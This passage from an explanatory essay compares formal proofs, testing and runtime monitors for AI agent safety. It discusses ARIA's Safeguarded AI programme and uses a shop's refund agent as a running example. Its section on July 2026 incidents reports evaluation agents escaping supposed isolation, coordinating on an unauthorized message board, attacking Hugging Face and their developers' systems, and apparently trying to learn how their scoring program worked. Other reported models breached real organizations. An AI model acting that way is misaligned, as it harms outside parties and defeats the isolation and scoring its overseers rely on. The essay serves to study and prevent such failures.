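Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing everything people might do, without probabilities, and proving that the specification holds whatever they do. The harness proof already treats the LLM this way. Treating customers the same way means assuming that any of them may be a thief. The 30-day wait then guarantees nothing, but a simpler rule that allows refunds only to the card that paid still works. The money goes back to the card's owner however many thieves there are, provided the payment network returns it to that card. The drawback is that honest customers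 can't get their refunds as gift cards.

For each of the three parts, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible methods by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
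| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated red-teaming | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The verifier's scale covers tests as well as proofs. A standard benchmark such as τ-bench is at level 2, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where we know how much of the system's possible behaviour the verifier hasn't covered. The proof about the refund gate is short enough to reach level 10, but the shop's specification is only at level 3 on its own scale. A perfect proof of a narrow rule can therefore score very highly on the verifier's scale and still miss the gift-card fraud.

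Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to a deeper theory of engineering.

### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan for a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

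A year later, ARIA cancelled the programme's £18m machine-learning strand, almost a third of its £59m budget. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every new frontier model over the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so the abilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

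In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change. The programme originally hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but this now looks unlikely to come in time. The programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's early ideas was a formally verified firewall for the power grids and water systems that now send control signals over the public internet.

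According to the late-2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, "blue teams" will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a central red team will attack each system. ARIA had not yet announced the teams chosen from its first call for this work, and the programme ends in 2027, so there is still little evidence about how well the plan works.

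ARIA presents the change as an increase in ambition. That is fair for the tools, but the first application has become much easier to model, because a firewall's specification is about messages and keys, while a clinical trial depends on human bodies.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world won't arrive soon. In his first example, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the software, but not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. If so, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate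 only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson then considers a machine that synthesizes DNA and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that the verifier would have to simulate a human body for years to predict what a new virus does to people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection and compares meeting the request to making a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

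One commenter on Dickson's post replied that the proposal was much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulated bodies. This answers the objection for listed pathogens but not for new ones, which are a large part of what worries Dickson. Similarly, the shop's harness can provably refuse any card on a list of stolen cards, but the list won't include a card stolen this morning.

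Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This is true, and it's a good reason to write the model down, but doing so doesn't make the beliefs more accurate. They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while the defender's model has to cover every plan the attacker might choose.

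A world model can also include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. Then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

The same formula applies to an agent's own errors over many steps, so a long run again requires a tiny ε. Unless ε can be bounded another way, showing that it is small enough requires observing as many clean steps as testing the agent directly would have taken.

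A conservative model is one such way. If the model allows everything the customer could do, there is no error rate to measure. But such a model can limit what the system is able to do, as when the shop lost its gift cards, and this makes the guarantee less useful.

### Unknown starting points and unknown victims

Even a perfect model requires data about the initial state of the world. Dickson points out that Google scientists spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells as well as on physics. They propose inferring such facts cautiously from data, but Dickson complains that they don't say how.

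Runtime checks address part of this objection. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the assumptions about roads and weather still hold, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't. Ammann's thesis includes similar monitors, which compare incoming observations with the mathematical model. This works for fog, because a sensor can detect it and the car can slow down, but not for the stolen card, because nothing the shop can see on the day of the refund distinguishes the thief from an honest customer. A runtime check is useful only if it can detect the broken assumption before the harm occurs and there is a safe alternative action.

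In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued that physics already has a complete theory of everyday phenomena. Another commenter replied that engineers rarely derive anything from that theory, and instead use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, check them by experiment, and overbuild to cover what they can't predict. The second commenter seems right when it comes to proving things about machines, because a verifier can't compute anything from that theory and needs approximations with known errors.

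A third commenter pointed out that proving some properties requires describing systems outside the program. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that it never triggers an undiscovered bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, she would need to describe every outside system the program might affect, including faults nobody has found, and even harmless-looking messages might trigger one. She could instead prove that the program sends nothing to any machine outside a fixed list, which requires no knowledge of other people's servers. However, the program can then do much less, and the servers on the list may have bugs too.

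Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether the machine on her bench is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this as an open problem. For software, a computer's hardware can partly solve it by confirming which operating system has loaded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this check for the programs that enforce an agent's policy, though it won't detect a faulty transistor. A company that runs its own harness can at least compare the running code with the code it verified, but its customers have to trust that it has done so.

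### What cheaper proofs would change

Omohundro's main answer to Dickson is that engineers should design systems that are easy to verify, and that AI will soon write the proofs quickly and cheaply. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small, trusted program can check each proof.

Some evidence supports the second half of this. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, had taken about 20 person-years. More recently, Google DeepMind used an AI system called AlphaProof Code to prove security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. This took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The AI found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. On older versions with known bugs, it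 identified the bugs and showed that no proof was possible while they remained.

The two projects aren't directly comparable. Signal's developers had already verified parts of the code, which sped up the project, and people gave input and reviewed the work at key stages. DeepMind didn't disclose the cost. But if a few weeks of AI work can replace even some of those person-years, far more harnesses and payment systems will be worth verifying.

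Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that there are theoretical limits too, and that even simplified forms of checking a system's meaning are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Omohundro's advice about design is a reasonable reply, because the limit applies to the hardest cases, which a designer can often avoid. Verifying the refund agent's gate meant checking only four reachable states because somebody designed it to be simple.

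Making proofs easier to produce does much less to answer the objections about the world. Dickson expects AI to help with proving theorems, but he thinks that modelling and specification are harder and that AI will transform them only once it is superhuman, which would be too late. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful and expect AI systems to propose specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. LLMs can already do some of this, as the work on translating policies showed. But the shop can't learn by reasoning alone how many of its customers use stolen cards. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and people will have to examine these carefully.

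Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for working on the safety of AI itself. He thinks building only verified tools in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Omohundro's aim was closer to verifying software than his critics had expected. When a critic asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he replied that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. The critic answered that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

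### Agents that left their tests

Assumptions about isolation proved wrong in July 2026, in the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cyber abilities when they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and they also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. The agents were running with reduced safeguards in the model, so the safety of the test depended heavily on keeping them isolated.

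METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. In August it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

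The failed assumption was that the agents could not reach each other or the outside world. In fact, they shared infrastructure. A formal check could have covered part of this. A solver can search a description of a network for any route from one machine to another, and a description that included the shared services would have shown that the agents could reach the same ones. It is harder to check whether the agents could get through those services. If the route depended on an unknown flaw in one of them, the check would have missed it unless the verifier had assumed that an attacker could take over any service the agents could reach.

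No check could have proved that the agents would not harm Hugging Face, for the same reason that nobody can prove a program harmless to every database on the internet. But OpenAI could have specified that traffic from the test goes only to listed machines.

The evaluation revealed the weakness, but it harmed another company in the process. It doesn't show how often the released models, with their normal safeguards, would do the same. A clean record in earlier tests of single agents would not have ruled out this behavior either. The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and 1,200 agents that pass messages to each other are closer to one trial than to 1,200.

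Anthropic's incidents were smaller. Anadolu Agency reported that on July 30 the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The failed assumption was that the test's configuration kept the agents away from real targets.

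A formal check is better suited to this kind of mistake than to the one at OpenAI. Cloud companies already use solvers to determine whether a customer's network settings leave a machine reachable from the internet, and such a check can run before every evaluation. It has to examine the actual settings, because a proof about the harness's code takes the configuration as given and would still have been valid with the wrong one. The evaluations measured what the models could do to a target, and a good score doesn't show whether the target is real.

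Testing isolation with a capable agent is risky, because an escape during the test is the very accident that isolation is meant to prevent. It makes sense to first prove what can be proved about the network, then run a harmless program that tries to contact the outside world, and only then run the agent.

### How each method supplies the other

Proofs and tests can be combined in the same way for the refund agent. When a model checker finds a counterexample, such as `lookup_order` followed by `refund`, a tester can replay it on the real harness. If the harness issues the refund, the bug is real, and the shop keeps the trace as a test to run after every change. If the harness blocks the refund, the model doesn't match the system, and every other proof about that model is in doubt until somebody finds out why.

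Red teams also help the verifier by finding problems that call for different repairs. The thief with the stolen card breaks no rule, so a red-teamer who plays her has found a gap in the specification, and the shop can add the rule about refunding the original card. If he gets two refunds by dropping the connection, the proof's model of the system is wrong. If he talks a payment clerk into changing the card on file, an assumption about people has failed. When a proof lists its assumptions, the red team can use them as targets.

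ARIA's contest between blue and red teams works on this basis, since the blue teams must state their assumptions and the attackers they have in mind. In HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel held up against sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Chip designers similarly prove small units correct, such as the circuit for division, and run random tests on the larger design.

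### Safety cases

The shop now has a mixture of theorems, test results and assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development would include training and internal tests, where the incidents of July 2026 happened.

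A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. Part of one for the refund agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness never makes a refund before an identity check succeeds | A model checker's proof, plus replayed counterexamples on the real harness | A tool that can move money without going through the harness |
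| An identity check succeeds only for the real customer | Red-team attempts and the shop's fraud records | A leak of customers' email addresses |
| Refunds return to the card that paid | A rule in the harness and test payments | A change at the payment company |
| At most one conversation in 1,000 contains a false email | 3,000 conversations without one | A new LLM, a new prompt or different customers |

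The shop can limit the overall risk by adding up the limits for the separate claims. If the identity check fails in at most 0.1% of conversations, the payment route in at most 0.01% and the emails in at most 0.1%, then something goes wrong in at most 0.21% of conversations, whether or not the failures are related. The proved claim adds nothing to this total, and proving more claims about the harness wouldn't lower it, so the shop would do better to spend any more money on the identity check or the emails.

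Multiplying failure rates is riskier because it works only if the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the standard calculation for redundant safeguards, in which two that each fail once in 100 times fail together once in 10,000. But if the shop uses two LLMs trained on similar text to look for false emails, the same misleading sentence may get past both.

A safety case is useful to outsiders only if they can check it. Kekatos and colleagues, in their review of fact-checking, use "warrant" for a record, separate from the verdict, of what somebody guaranteed and on what grounds. A regulator or insurer could run a small program to recheck the shop's proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Test results are harder for outsiders to check, because they have to trust the tester's account of which agent was running and how many failures the tester discarded. They can repeat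 the tests, but they have to pay for them again.

### What the methods cost

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) gives the sums on offer for the cybersecurity work: £2.5m to £3.5m for each blue team and £2m to £3m for the red team. One red team will attack the work of several blue teams, so testing costs less per system here, but it still needs a large budget. Few shops need anything on this scale. For them, the costs differ in kind as well as in size:

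| Cost | Testing the agent | Proving rules about the harness | Enforcing rules during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labour | Writing cases and judging the results | Writing the model and the rules, then checking that they match the system | Writing the rules and connecting every tool to the monitor |
| Computing | Grows as the failures get rarer | Small for a simple harness, but can grow exponentially with its complexity | A check on every tool call |
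| Delay for customers | None | None | Milliseconds for simple rules, a minute or more if an LLM writes a policy for each request |
| Legitimate actions blocked | None | None | Depends on how well the rules fit the task |
| A new LLM | Repeat the tests | Nothing, if the proof allows any LLM | Measure the blocked actions again |
| A new tool | Test the new tool and its effects on the rest | Update the model and the proof | Write new rules |

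The cost of testing depends heavily on how often the shop changes its LLM. At ten pence a conversation, the 3,000 clean conversations that support the claim about emails cost £300. A shop that switches models every month would spend £3,600 a year on them, plus the wages of whoever reads the emails. Monthly tests for a failure rate below one in a million would cost £3.6m a year, about what ARIA offers a blue team. The shop needs to revisit the proof about the gate only when the harness or its tools change, for example when a developer adds a tool for store credit. Such a change may affect only a small part of the tests.

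The cost of wrongly blocking customers is easy to leave out of the budget. Suppose a monitor wrongly refuses 1% of the shop's 10,000 conversations a day, and a clerk paid £15 an hour needs five minutes to sort out each one. That is 100 conversations a day at £1.25 each, or about £46,000 a year, far more than the monthly tests for false emails cost. This figure excludes customers who give up and the extra computing when the agent retries after a refusal, which is the verifier tax described earlier. A stricter rule may still be worth it if the fraud it prevents would cost more, but the shop has to measure both costs on real conversations.
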